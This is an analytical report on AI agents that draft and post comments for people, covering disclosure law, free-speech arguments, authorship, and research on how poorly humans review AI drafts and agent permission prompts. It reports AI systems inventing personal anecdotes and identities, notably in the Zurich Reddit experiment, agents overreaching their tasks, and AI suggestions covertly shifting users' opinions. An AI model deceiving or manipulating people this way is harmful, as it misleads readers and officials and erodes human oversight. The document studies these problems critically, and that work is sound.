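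Agencies may check for AI with verification tools that meet the AI Transparency Act's standards. If those tools still work only on images, video and audio, they will not help with emailed comments.

Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, which campaigns for open government and free expression, opposed the bill. Oakland Privacy argued that officials had no clear criteria for deciding which comments came from humans, and would probably have to invade commenters' privacy to decide correctly. People can comment at a local meeting in California anonymously or under an alias. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could declare someone an AI and then ignore their comment or refuse their records request. The protection for a person's own use of AI addresses part of this concern. But the Coalition also wanted to protect a journalist who uses AI to send the same records request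 to 400 cities, which isn't ordinary participation.

The Comment Integrity and Management Act, a 2024 House bill, would have required federal agencies to verify that a human had submitted each electronic comment. It did not become law, and no federal law on AI-written comments seems to have passed since.

### Laws that apply without mentioning agents

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has had a rule against fake reviews since October 2024. The rule bars businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews and testimonials that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, used the product or had the experience described. It covers AI-written reviews but doesn't ban honest ones. For example, a forklift supplier's AI might write a testimonial for a customer, Helen, claiming that her forklifts break down half as often as before, and she might approve it without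 reading it. If the figure is invented, the testimonial misrepresents her experience even though she approved it.

The FTC has been less consistent about companies that supply writing tools. In 2024 it acted against Rytr, whose service turned a few words into detailed reviews with specifics the user had never provided. In December 2025 it set the order aside, partly because it thought the order burdened AI innovation.

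The FTC's endorsement guidance requires people to disclose a connection, such as payment or employment, that readers wouldn't expect and that could affect how they judge the endorsement. If Helen's agent praises her employer's delivery service, the comment should disclose that she works there. This duty arises because of her job, so it also applies if she types the praise herself. An endorsement must also reflect the endorser's honest opinion, and text Helen hasn't read may not reflect hers.

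The main criminal law covering falsely attributed comments to a federal agency is the false-statements statute. It applies to someone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. A false statement is material if it could influence the decision. A forger's defence that the name makes no difference to an agency that weighs only arguments would be weak if the comment claimed first-hand experience or the agency was counting supporters.

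That statute doesn't normally cover a letter to a county board. A separate California law prohibits impersonating a real person online without consent, but only if the impersonator aims to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. The consultant could argue that he meant Helen no harm, but a prosecutor could argue that he was defrauding the agency. The law doesn't cover invented people.

These older laws can work when investigators obtain a company's records. In 2021 New York's attorney general reached settlements worth more than $4 million with three of the marketing firms behind the fake net neutrality comments of 2017. She did not find that the broadband companies that paid for the campaign had broken the law.

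### The case against a general label

Someone who wants to challenge a law requiring labels on all AI-written comments could argue as follows:

1. A comment that a person publishes with AI's help is that person's speech.
2. A law that makes her label it compels her to say something she would not otherwise say.
3. Outside special areas such as advertising, courts uphold compelled speech only if it is closely tailored to an important public interest.
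4. A rule for every AI-written comment is not closely tailored, because many such comments deceive nobody in a harmful way.

In a letter of concern to legislators about AB 410, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that a universal duty to disclose, unlike one limited to malicious or deceptive bots, serves no significant interest and violates the First Amendment. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called both claims debatable and replied to them.

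### Is it the person's speech?

In response to the first premise, the committee argues that the link between AI output and a human speaker can become too weak for constitutional protection. It cites Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about whether states could override social networks' moderation decisions. Barrett suggested that technology may weaken the connection between what a system does and a person's right to free speech. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that AI has no speech rights, though restricting its output might violate people's rights. The committee also cites Eugene Volokh and colleagues, who accept that AI text may convey a person's ideas if that person has shaped it carefully.

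EFF pointed out that humans write the code for even sophisticated chatbots. The committee answered that programmers of modern AI don't choose its sentences and often can't predict them. That is a good argument against treating the programmer as the speaker, but Helen has a much stronger claim to be the speaker.

Her edited draft is clearly her speech, since she supplied the point and revised the words. Her approved draft probably is too, because the First Amendment protects people who choose to publish words that others wrote, such as newspaper editors and people who sign petitions, and they don't have to prove that they thought hard first. The first premise is weakest for a standing permission, where nobody chose the particular text. Even then, Tom might have a right to read what an agent writes, since the Supreme Court in 1965 upheld Americans' right to receive political mail from abroad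 without having to request it from the post office. But a law that only adds a label doesn't stop him from reading it.

### Is a label compelled speech?

The second premise is fairly secure, because a required label adds words to a person's comment. The committee accepts that compelled speech raises the same constitutional concerns as compelled silence. But it quotes a 2018 appeals court decision to argue that courts apply a lower standard to disclosure rules and "routinely" uphold them. That decision is weak support for a label. It concerned a New York rule that made charities give the state their donor lists, not a rule that makes people add words to their own speech, and the Supreme Court struck down a similar California rule in 2021.

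The committee's better argument is that the requirement is modest. AB 410 would have let a bot discuss anything as long as it identified itself, and a short factual notice is a lighter burden than a ban. But a notice can reduce readers' trust in the speaker, as Schilke and Reimann found. A speaker can cite that loss of trust as a burden, and the state can cite it as evidence that readers care about the information.

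AB 410 required a notice that the bot "is a bot and not a human being". This is true of an account that posts by itself, but it would be misleading on Helen's approved reply, because a human chose to publish it. A state would have great difficulty defending a compelled statement that misinforms readers, so it has good reason to exempt approved drafts or write a different notice for them.

### Is the public interest strong enough?

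The committee believes people have an important interest in knowing whether they are talking to a human or a machine in almost any setting where they could reasonably confuse the two. Tom's mistake about who answered him partly supports this view. But politicians' speechwriters also leave audiences with a false idea of who wrote the words, and nobody requires a label on their speeches. Supporters of a label for AI would need to explain why it is different. Two possible reasons are its scale and an agent's ability to reply with no human involved.

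The fourth premise is a stronger objection to a rule for all AI-assisted text than to a rule for agents that converse unattended. The duty in the amended AB 410 was closer to a rule for unattended agents, but it still had no exception for harmless exchanges, which was EFF's complaint.

### Anonymous speech

The Supreme Court has long protected anonymous political speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it sided with a woman whom Ohio had fined for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. An "AI" label is less intrusive than Ohio's rule because it reveals how someone produced a comment without identifying them.

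Enforcement is the bigger threat to anonymity. If someone accuses an anonymous account of being an unlabelled bot, its owner may have to identify herself to prove that she is human. EFF raised this problem in 2018 about a draft of SB 1001 that would have made platforms investigate suspected bots, a requirement that legislators later removed. Oakland Privacy makes the same objection to SB 1159 in its point about aliases at public meetings.

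The European Commission's view that an agent must identify the person it acts for would be especially hard to apply in the United States. Such a requirement would remove the protection that *McIntyre* recognised from a whistleblower who uses an agent to post under a pseudonym, though it would add little for Helen, who already posts under her own name.

### Why narrower rules are safer

Advertising has weaker constitutional protection than political opinion. A state may ban misleading advertisements, and it may require factual, uncontroversial information in others if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception. These principles support laws on customer service bots and fake reviews, but disputes remain. MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026) reports the advertising industry's complaint that California's new disclosure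 rule "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech".

The law on disclosure in elections is less straightforward. The Supreme Court upheld disclaimers on political advertisements in *Citizens United* (2010), but it had earlier ruled against Ohio over Margaret McIntyre's leaflets, which were also about a public vote. California passed three laws on election deepfakes in 2024. Courts blocked the one that banned certain deceptive material and the one that made platforms remove or label it, according to the committee's analysis of SB 1159. The analysis mentions no block on the third, which only requires campaigns to disclose that they used AI to alter their material.

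SB 1001 is fairly likely to survive a First Amendment challenge because it applies only in a limited setting and requires an intent to deceive. The Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment protects some lies, but it doesn't protect fraud, and tricking people to sell them something is close to fraud. SB 1159's ban on false representations has a similar justification, although the bill's test of ordinary volume could burden a citizen who comments unusually often.

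A future bill could avoid many of the objections by requiring a label only on posts that no human individually approved. The bill would cover Helen's agent when it posts under a standing permission, but not when she taps to approve each reply. However, the owner of any automated account could then avoid the label by tapping to approve each post.

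## Whether approving a draft makes a person its author

A rule that exempts approved posts from a label assumes that tapping "Approve" makes an agent's text the user's own. Whether it does depends partly on what "own" means, because a person can be connected to a text in several ways. The sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished three roles in 1981. *The Fabricated Front* (2026), which applies his ideas to AI at work, summarises them: the animator produces the words, the author composes them, and the principal is the one whose position they establish. When a press secretary reads out a statement, she is the animator, the speechwriter is the author, and the office she represents is the principal.

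Helen is always her agent's principal, meaning the person it acts for, but she is a comment's principal in Goffman's sense only if the position in the comment is her own.

Tom sees Helen's name and assumes she fills all three roles. He is nearly right about the edited draft, since Helen posts it and holds the view, but she shares the writing with a chatbot. The agent composes and submits the approved draft, so Helen can claim it only as its principal. Under a standing permission, the agent again does both, and the comment may have no principal because nobody had taken the position when it appeared. The trade association is the author of the campaign letter, and if Helen agrees with the letter, she and the association are both its principals. The consultant who files a comment in Helen's name is its animator, and the position is his or his client's, although Helen appears to fill every role.

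### Speeches, letters and cards

People have long accepted words that the named person didn't write. Voters know that presidents have speechwriters. They expect a speech to give the president's policy and don't much mind who wrote it. A speaker also has to say every word aloud, which is much better evidence that she has read the text than tapping a phone to approve a draft.

A customer who gets a letter confirming a delivery date may guess that the manager's secretary wrote it. He needs the date to be right and the manager to have authorised it. An official who opens a form letter expects only that the signer agrees with it. Someone who receives a birthday card knows that a company printed the verse and that the sender's part was to remember the date and choose the card. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) point out in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* that handwriting usually marks authorship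 in personal mail, even if it is only a note on a printed card.

In each of these cases, the reader knows roughly what the named person contributed. *The Fabricated Front* argues that AI brings the same division of roles into ordinary settings where nothing signals this and people assume that whoever delivers the words also wrote them. For example, Tom has no reason to suspect that a 24-word comment from a former colleague was ghostwritten.

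A convention could develop in which everyone assumes that agents write the comments on professional networks. Tom would then read Helen's reply as he reads a printed birthday card, and it would no longer mislead him about who wrote it. But the reply would also mean less to him than the card, because the card at least shows that somebody remembered his birthday.

### The argument from adoption

Someone who thinks approval is enough could argue as follows:

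1. A person can make another's words her own by adopting them.
2. To adopt words, she has to understand them and agree with them.
3. Approving a draft supplies both.
4. So an approved draft is her statement.

One participant in Draxler and colleagues' study said that AI help should be fine "as long as the person using the AI reviews the text".

People can adopt words that someone else wrote, as they do when they sign a petition, take a marriage vow or say "I agree with Sarah" in a meeting. English courts accept some evidence on this basis. A solicitor can write up a witness's statement, which the witness then signs as true, though the rules ask for the witness's own words where practicable. Adoption commits these people to the words as principals, but it doesn't make them authors, just as taking marriage vows doesn't mean that a couple wrote the marriage service.

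The second premise is too strict for some purposes. A customer who ticks a box without reading the terms has usually accepted them legally, whatever he understood, but nobody can learn from them what he thinks. Tom wants to know what Helen thinks, so it makes sense to require that she understand the draft and agree with it. Those conditions are not enough for some comments, such as a report of something that happened to her.

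Most of the argument depends on the third premise, which is false if Helen doesn't read the draft and can be false even if she does.

### What a careful reader agrees to

The political paragraphs that Röttger and colleagues collected are a favourable test of the third premise, because the writers had set out their own opinions before they saw the AI version. In just over half of the cases where they preferred the AI paragraph to their own, they said they did so because it reflected their opinion better. They had compared two texts and chosen one, which is much more than Helen did by the lift.

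But the AI paragraphs still made the writers seem more extreme than most of them wanted. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, Röttger and colleagues had some of them acknowledge a notice before editing and again before choosing. One version of the notice warned that AI tends to make the user's political opinion seem more extreme. Writers who saw a notice edited the AI text and preferred it about as often as those who saw none. The researchers conclude that human review is "at best a weak safeguard".

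That conclusion may be a little too harsh. The study measured distortion by comparing the AI paragraph with the writer's own, and some people hold strong opinions but write about them weakly. For them, the AI's more extreme paragraph could be more accurate. The writers also had little at stake, and might have edited more if their names had been on the text.

In another follow-up, Röttger and colleagues had software generate several drafts and pick the one whose stance seemed closest to the writer's own text. This cut the exaggeration by more than half, but it also reduced how often writers preferred the AI paragraph, from 59 to 49 per cent. People evidently like some of what comes with the exaggeration, such as sounding confident. An agent that learns from which drafts its user approves might therefore learn to overstate her views.

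A reader can also miss a change in meaning because the new wording looks so much like the old. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three AI models revise 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written before ChatGPT existed. One student had argued that America was perhaps not ready because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A Claude model, told to edit only the grammar, reversed this reason by writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", but kept the conclusion that America was not ready.

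Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot however they liked. The proportion of essays that took no side was 69 per cent higher among people who relied heavily on the chatbot than among the 45 people who didn't have one. The heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result as the people who wrote alone, and an approve button probably records satisfaction. People who used the chatbot only for information or advice wrote essays much like those written without one.

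The heavy users chose to rely on AI that much, which weakens the comparison. People without a firm opinion may be the most likely to let a chatbot write the essay, in which case AI didn't cause all of the difference.

AI made opinions look more extreme in one study and more neutral in the other, probably because Röttger's models always had information about which side the writer was on, whereas someone who asks a chatbot an open question gives it no side to take. Helen's agent was in much the same position as that chatbot, because it had an old email about picking errors but no record of her opinion of four-day weeks.

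### An anecdote that never happened

Suppose Tom later asks whether a shorter week helps parents, and Helen's agent drafts: "It does. One of our pickers told me she could finally take her daughter swimming." Helen reads the draft carefully. She believes that shorter weeks help parents, and several people in the trial had young children, so one of them could easily have said this. She approves the comment, but the agent made the story up.

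Helen understood the draft and agreed with its point, so she meets the conditions in the adoption argument, but the comment is still false. The argument fails because "agree" can mean either holding an opinion or vouching for an event. Helen can make the opinion hers by approving the draft, but vouching for the conversation would require her to know it happened, and she has no memory of it.

She could have caught the invention by asking herself which picker it was. If she remembered the conversation, she could approve the draft, and if she was sure it never happened, she would delete the sentence. Most likely she would be unsure, because managers hear a lot of small talk and the trial was three years ago. She should then cut the sentence, even though it is the best one in the comment. People who write from memory face this choice less often, because a story they can't remember rarely occurs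 to them.

AI can also remove real experience from a draft. In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, essays written with heavy AI use contained about half as many pronouns as those written without it, which the researchers interpret as a move away from first-person argument. Statistics and expert opinion were more common. If a picker really had told Helen about the swimming lessons, an AI rewrite might have replaced the story with a general claim about work-life balance. Helen could agree with that claim too, but Tom would have lost the only information he couldn't get elsewhere.

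### When adopting the words is enough

Readers don't always need the named person to have composed a text. Whether adoption is enough depends on what they rely on her for.

| Kind of comment | What the reader relies on | Is approval enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Routine announcement | The facts are right and she authorised it | Yes, if she checks the facts |
| Opinion | She holds the view | Usually, if she reads it and agrees |
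| Claim to expertise | She is able to judge whether it is right | Only if she uses that ability on the draft |
| First-person testimony | It happened and she remembers it | Only if every detail matches her memory |
| Condolences | She thought about the bereaved person | Rarely |

Few people would care who wrote a notice that Helen's warehouse will close on Monday, but authorship matters more in a message of condolence. If Tom's mother dies and Helen's agent drafts "She was always kind to me", the sentence may be true and Helen may mean it. But Tom values the message largely because he thinks Helen stopped to remember his mother, and Helen may have learned of the death from the draft. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports that people treat messages labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character, which is much of what a condolence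 conveys. Helen could address this by adding a memory of her own, much as people write a line inside a printed card.

Expertise is a less obvious case. Clients accept a senior engineer's signature on a junior colleague's calculations because she could have found a mistake and was supposed to look for one. Helen can similarly stand behind an AI-written paragraph on picking errors if she checks it against what she knows. But an agent can easily write beyond its user's knowledge. If Helen approves a convincing paragraph on employment law that she can't assess, Tom will take it for the judgement of someone who has had to apply that law.

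Medical journals have had to define authorship because researchers sometimes put their names on papers that others wrote. Under the criteria Draxler and colleagues cite, an author must have contributed significantly to the conception or analysis, drafted or critically revised the text, approved the final version, and taken responsibility for the work. Helen's tap would count as approval, and she might also accept responsibility, but she would not meet the first two conditions.

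American copyright law also separates composing from adopting. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) states that AI output can be protected only where a human author determined "sufficient expressive elements". Creative changes to the output can count, but prompts alone are not enough. The Office also rejected "authorship by adoption", the theory that users become authors by accepting what the AI produces. Law professor Daniel Gervais had compared this to the Office with wanting a picture of an elephant at sunset and finding one in a gallery, which doesn't make the finder its painter.

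The comparison with copyright is limited because copyright determines who may control the copying of a text, not whose opinion the text expresses. It also doesn't protect ideas. Helen's main contribution to the edited draft was the point that errors rose and then fell. That point is what matters to Tom, but it gives her no copyright. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) reports that academics cared most about owning the ideas and content, while creative writers cared about the language. A warehouse manager discussing picking errors is presumably more like the academics.

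### Signing words that don't feel like one's own

It would be some evidence for the adoption argument if approving a draft made people feel like its author. Draxler and colleagues tested a similar question in July 2022, with 30 people and GPT-3, an early language model. Each participant produced four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words of an AI postcard, chose one of three AI postcards, and received an AI postcard that they couldn't change. They then published the postcards on a website with a blank field for the author's name.

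Participants said the AI postcards belonged more to the AI than the ones they had written themselves did. But for each of the three AI methods, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI in the author field, and most of the others put their own names. The researchers call this gap the AI Ghostwriter Effect. Editing gave people a greater sense of control than choosing or receiving a text, but didn't clearly make them feel the postcard was more their own. With only 30 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

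People credited the AI much more often when the form listed it as a possible author. In a second study, 96 participants each received two postcards, one supposedly by an AI and one supposedly by a human ghostwriter called Sasha, though AI had written both. Participants picked each postcard's author from a list. 71 named the AI as the author of the supposed AI postcard, and 79 named the ghostwriter as the author of the other. The studies differed in other ways too, but many people in the first may have signed their own names mainly because they assumed the blank author field was meant for their name. An agent's approval screen might have the same effect if its only options are to publish under the user's name or not at all.

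Later research suggests why approving a draft would produce little sense of ownership. According to *Vibe Interventions* (2026), people come to feel that something is theirs by controlling it, knowing it closely and investing in it. Helen could veto the reply to Tom, but she knew only its first line and had invested almost nothing in it. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) summarises experiments in which people's sense of ownership fell more when AI suggested whole paragraphs than when it suggested sentences, and was higher when they worked the suggestions into their text by hand. The paper proposes getting people to write longer prompts, which *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes as a partial remedy.

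A feeling of ownership doesn't settle whose statement a comment is. A politician may feel no attachment to a speech that states her policy exactly, and a plagiarist may come to feel that a stolen poem is his own. The longer prompt is still useful because it makes the person supply more of the content before AI writes anything, which leaves less for her to adopt afterwards.

### Opinions that come from the draft

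An agent's draft may also change the opinion it is supposed to express. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that suggested text as they typed and that the researchers had set to argue for one side. A separate group of 500 judges assessed the posts. The assistant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that people who used the assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and that most didn't notice its bias. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, described how the process feels to the writer as "I'm expressing my own thoughts with some aid".

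To study how this happens, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, replayed writing sessions to 19 people who had used a similar assistant, asked what they had been thinking, and analysed records of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions typically appeared after a two-second pause, often before the writer had worked out what to say. People then began judging the suggestions instead of looking for their own ideas. Topics the AI suggested tended to appear in the final text, even after the researchers accounted for words people had accepted directly. The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the result, and the adoption argument relies on that same freedom.

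The effect also appears on more contentious subjects. In two experiments with 2,582 people, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues found that participants' attitudes moved towards the AI assistant's position on issues including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. beSpacific reproduces their March 2026 abstract in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. Naaman told Scientific American that the team had warned people about the bias before and after they wrote, and that "nothing helped".

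These experiments don't directly apply to an agent that presents a finished draft. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that suggestions during writing moved opinions more than ready-made arguments did, probably because people persuade themselves when they write out a view. Approving a finished comment is more like reading a ready-made argument, so it may change Helen's mind less than writing alongside an AI would, even though she contributes less to the text. Her edited draft is somewhat protected from the AI's influence because she typed her point before the chatbot wrote anything. The researchers also made their assistants deliberately one-sided, and most commercial agents presumably aren't.

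An agent can influence its user even without a political bias. *The Fabricated Front* describes workers who use AI to say what an archived version of themselves would have written. Helen's agent draws on her old mail. If she has changed her mind since 2023, its drafts may still express her former opinion, and she may keep approving them because they sound like her.

### Editors and friends influence people too

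Even so, an opinion that Helen forms by reading a draft can be her own. People get opinions from newspapers, colleagues and friends. If an editor talks a writer out of her conclusion, the new conclusion is still the writer's. If outside influence disqualified an opinion, nobody would have opinions of their own. If Helen reads the agent's case for four-day weeks, finds it convincing and still believes it a month later, it would be strange to say that the view belongs to her software.

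This reply is right about opinions that survive some thought. But a friend who argues for four-day weeks at dinner is obviously trying to persuade her, so she can allow for that, whereas most people in these experiments didn't notice the assistant's influence. She also has time after dinner to change her mind. An agent's draft comes with a publish button, so she can announce an opinion within seconds of first reading it. She may then defend it partly because she has said it in public.

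Friends also disagree with one another, whereas millions of people may use agents that run on the same model. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* warns that one biased model could shift a whole population's opinion on a policy. Even a small influence would matter to anyone who treats comments as independent opinions.

For example, agents might draft the same argument for 100 people, 50 of whom already agree with it. Those 50 approve their drafts, and so do 30 others who are persuaded when they read the argument. All 80 people could honestly call the view their own. But an official who assumes that they all reached it independently will count 80 people instead of 50, an overestimate of 60 per cent.

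## Whether checking each item works in practice

A person can adopt an agent's draft only if she reads it, and the European Commission also expects her to check the facts if she relies on its exception for reviewed text. Most of the evidence on whether people do this comes from doctors and programmers, who already approve AI drafts and AI agents' requests at work. Nobody seems to have measured how carefully people approve social media replies, so the findings need some adjustment before they apply to Helen.

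### What a real review needs

Helen first has to see the conversation, because the reply to Tom reads well by itself and only someone who has read his post can tell whether it answers him. She needs time to read both texts. She also has to know whether the claims are true or be able to find out, which here means having access to the 2023 email.

Helen must be able to edit the draft as well as reject it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a choice between allowing and denying as the minimal form of approval. If Helen likes three of the draft's four sentences, that choice pushes her to accept the fourth too.

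The last condition is that she can reject a draft without being worse off. An employee whose manager counts replies is worse off each time she rejects a draft. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, not growing trust. One practitioner refused several requests, but the agent continued another way. If Helen's agent answers each rejection with a new draft, approving the second one is the quickest way to stop the requests.

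Now suppose her app shows forty drafts as a stack of cards, each with two lines of text and a large "Approve" button. Tom's post and the old email are on other screens, editing takes several taps, and a red number stays on the app until she clears the stack. She approves every comment individually, but hardly any of the conditions for a real review are met.

### Forty drafts a day

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that speed, a 200-word post and a 60-word reply take about 65 seconds to read, and forty such pairs take about 44 minutes. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, according to Education Progress, so most would need 35 to 59 minutes. If Helen spent eight seconds on each pair, she would finish all forty in just over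 five minutes but have time to read only about 32 of the 260 words in each.

These times cover only reading. If a quarter of the drafts contain a claim that takes two minutes to look up, looking them up adds another 20 minutes.

She would need 50 seconds to read the 200-word post and 90 seconds to type a 60-word reply at 40 words a minute, so writing each reply herself would take 2 minutes 20 seconds plus thinking time. Reading a draft properly instead saves her about 75 seconds, and a single two-minute search more than uses that up. Much of the time an agent seems to save her therefore comes from not checking its work.

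Suppose an agent writes 40 drafts a day and 2 per cent of them contain a false claim. That makes about 292 such drafts a year. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of them lets through about 29, and one who catches 30 per cent lets through about 204. The error rate and both catch rates are only illustrative, since the real ones depend on the agent, the subject and the reviewer.

Helen would also find it hard to notice her own carelessness. With a 2 per cent error rate, approving everything unread gives the right result 98 times out of 100, and she would never hear about most of her mistakes.

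### What doctors do with AI drafts

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's suggestions. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem the software didn't flag. Helen makes an error of commission when she approves the invented six weeks, and she would make an error of omission if she didn't notice that the draft leaves out the overtime bill.

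The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when correcting them took more work. On a phone, approving a reply takes one tap, while rewriting a sentence takes dozens.

The closest well-studied case to Helen's approved draft is probably a doctor's AI-drafted message to a patient. The doctor sees the patient's question with a draft answer, and can send it, edit it or write something else. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors received 18 patient messages with AI drafts, four of which contained errors. According to the summary by epocrates, the doctors sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unchanged, and between 13 and 15 of the 20 failed to deal with an error adequately. If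 13 to 15 is the range across the individual errors, only 25 to 35 per cent of doctors caught each one, which is close to the careless reviewer's 30 per cent. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one message containing an error. Three quarters of the doctors had called the drafts safe.

The study was small, and the doctors may have been less careful than at work because nobody could get hurt. Helen has the advantage of knowing her own warehouse better than a doctor knows a fictional patient, but she has much less reason to look closely, because a wrong figure about picking errors won't injure anyone.

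Doctors in real clinics are choosier about which drafts they use. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to count errors in the drafts for 1,570 messages. Clinicians had used only 132 of the drafts. These averaged 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 in the drafts they didn't use, so they evidently avoided many bad ones. However, a few subtle faults were slightly more common in the drafts they used. One was failing to tell a patient to seek more urgent care, which is hard to spot because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

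A busy doctor can ignore an AI draft without reading it, so low use doesn't prove careful review. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4 per cent of their AI drafts. The software drafted an answer to every message, including the 80 per cent that got no response, which gave the staff more to read. An agent that drafts replies to every post in Helen's trade would also give her more to read.

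Review can work well when people put in the time. *For the record*, a survey of dictation software in healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. This 88 per cent reduction is close to the careful reviewer's catch rate. The survey also reports simulations in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note. At that pace, forty drafts would take three hours. Medical notes are longer and more consequential than comments about warehouses, so Helen could go faster, but probably not as fast as eight seconds per draft.

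Even a careful reader can miss a mistake that she shares with the software. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a study in which pathologists estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. When the AI's figure matched a pathologist's own wrong estimate, the pathologist became more attached to that estimate, an effect the researchers called false confirmation. If Helen wrongly remembers the trial as lasting three months and once told her agent so, a draft that repeats her mistake by mentioning "our three-month trial" will seem to confirm her memory.

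The same study found that time pressure weakened this effect, the opposite of what one might expect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reviews other work on time pressure and finds that it made people rely on automation more in some experiments and less in others. Helen can't check a draft she has no time to read, but even with more time she may not question it.

### How often people approve what agents ask

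Programmers who use AI agents approve far more requests in a day than doctors do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. This rate does not by itself show careless review, because if 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of them.

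A better test uses a request that everyone ought to refuse. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 13.6 per cent refused it. They blocked about 17 per cent of such commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

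Anthropic published these results to explain why the automated check was becoming the default, so it had a reason to want the human reviewers to look bad. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

People did better in a smaller experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which an agent tried to do more than its task required. Participants who had to decide on each action approved 40.3 per cent of the ones that went too far. Others wrote rules in advance for what the agent could do by itself, which was the nearest thing to a standing permission. In the first 94 usable submissions, these rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than item-by-item approval,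 with a confidence interval from about 10 to 40 points. Although per-item approval let a lot through, this difference is the best experimental reason for keeping it.

Users do not necessarily keep approving each item, though. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces an Anthropic study of how people use the coding agent over time. New users let it run without manual approval about 20 per cent of the time, and people with 750 or more sessions did so more than 40 per cent of the time, according to the summary by jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9 per cent, up from 5. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Anthropic attributes the change partly to growing trust, but notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may have been changing a setting they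 never wanted.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives a less encouraging explanation, that too many uninformative prompts drive people to choose "always allow". It examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with people's files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions go ahead automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't explain what the action would do. Because the reports cover only mishaps, they can't show how often choosing "always allow" turns out fine.

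Comments are easier to check than computer commands in that Helen can read them in plain English, whereas many programmers can't tell what a long command will do. But a programmer who approves a bad command often finds out when something breaks, and Helen gets no such warning if she approves a false anecdote. Watching the agent and stepping in when needed also works much better in a coding session than in a public thread, where Tom may read a reply before Helen gets to it.

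### The Zurich experiment

The best-known case of human-approved AI comments, which fatigue and haste can't explain, took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. Members state an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone whose comment changes their mind. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI comments there between November 2024 and March 2025.

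The researchers' draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how software picked new posts that the AI could answer without recent knowledge and randomly assigned each one to one of three methods. In the first, the AI saw only the post. In the second, it also received the poster's probable age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI had guessed from up to 100 of that person's earlier posts and comments. The third used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the software generated 16 replies, and an AI judge compared them in a knockout tournament. The winning reply appeared on the forum after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment before it was published.

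Many of the comments included invented personal details. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed comments written as if by a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used an AI model to classify 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9 per cent claimed a first-person identity and 64.7 per cent appealed to personal experience. The model may have misclassified some, but the researchers must have approved hundreds of invented personal claims.

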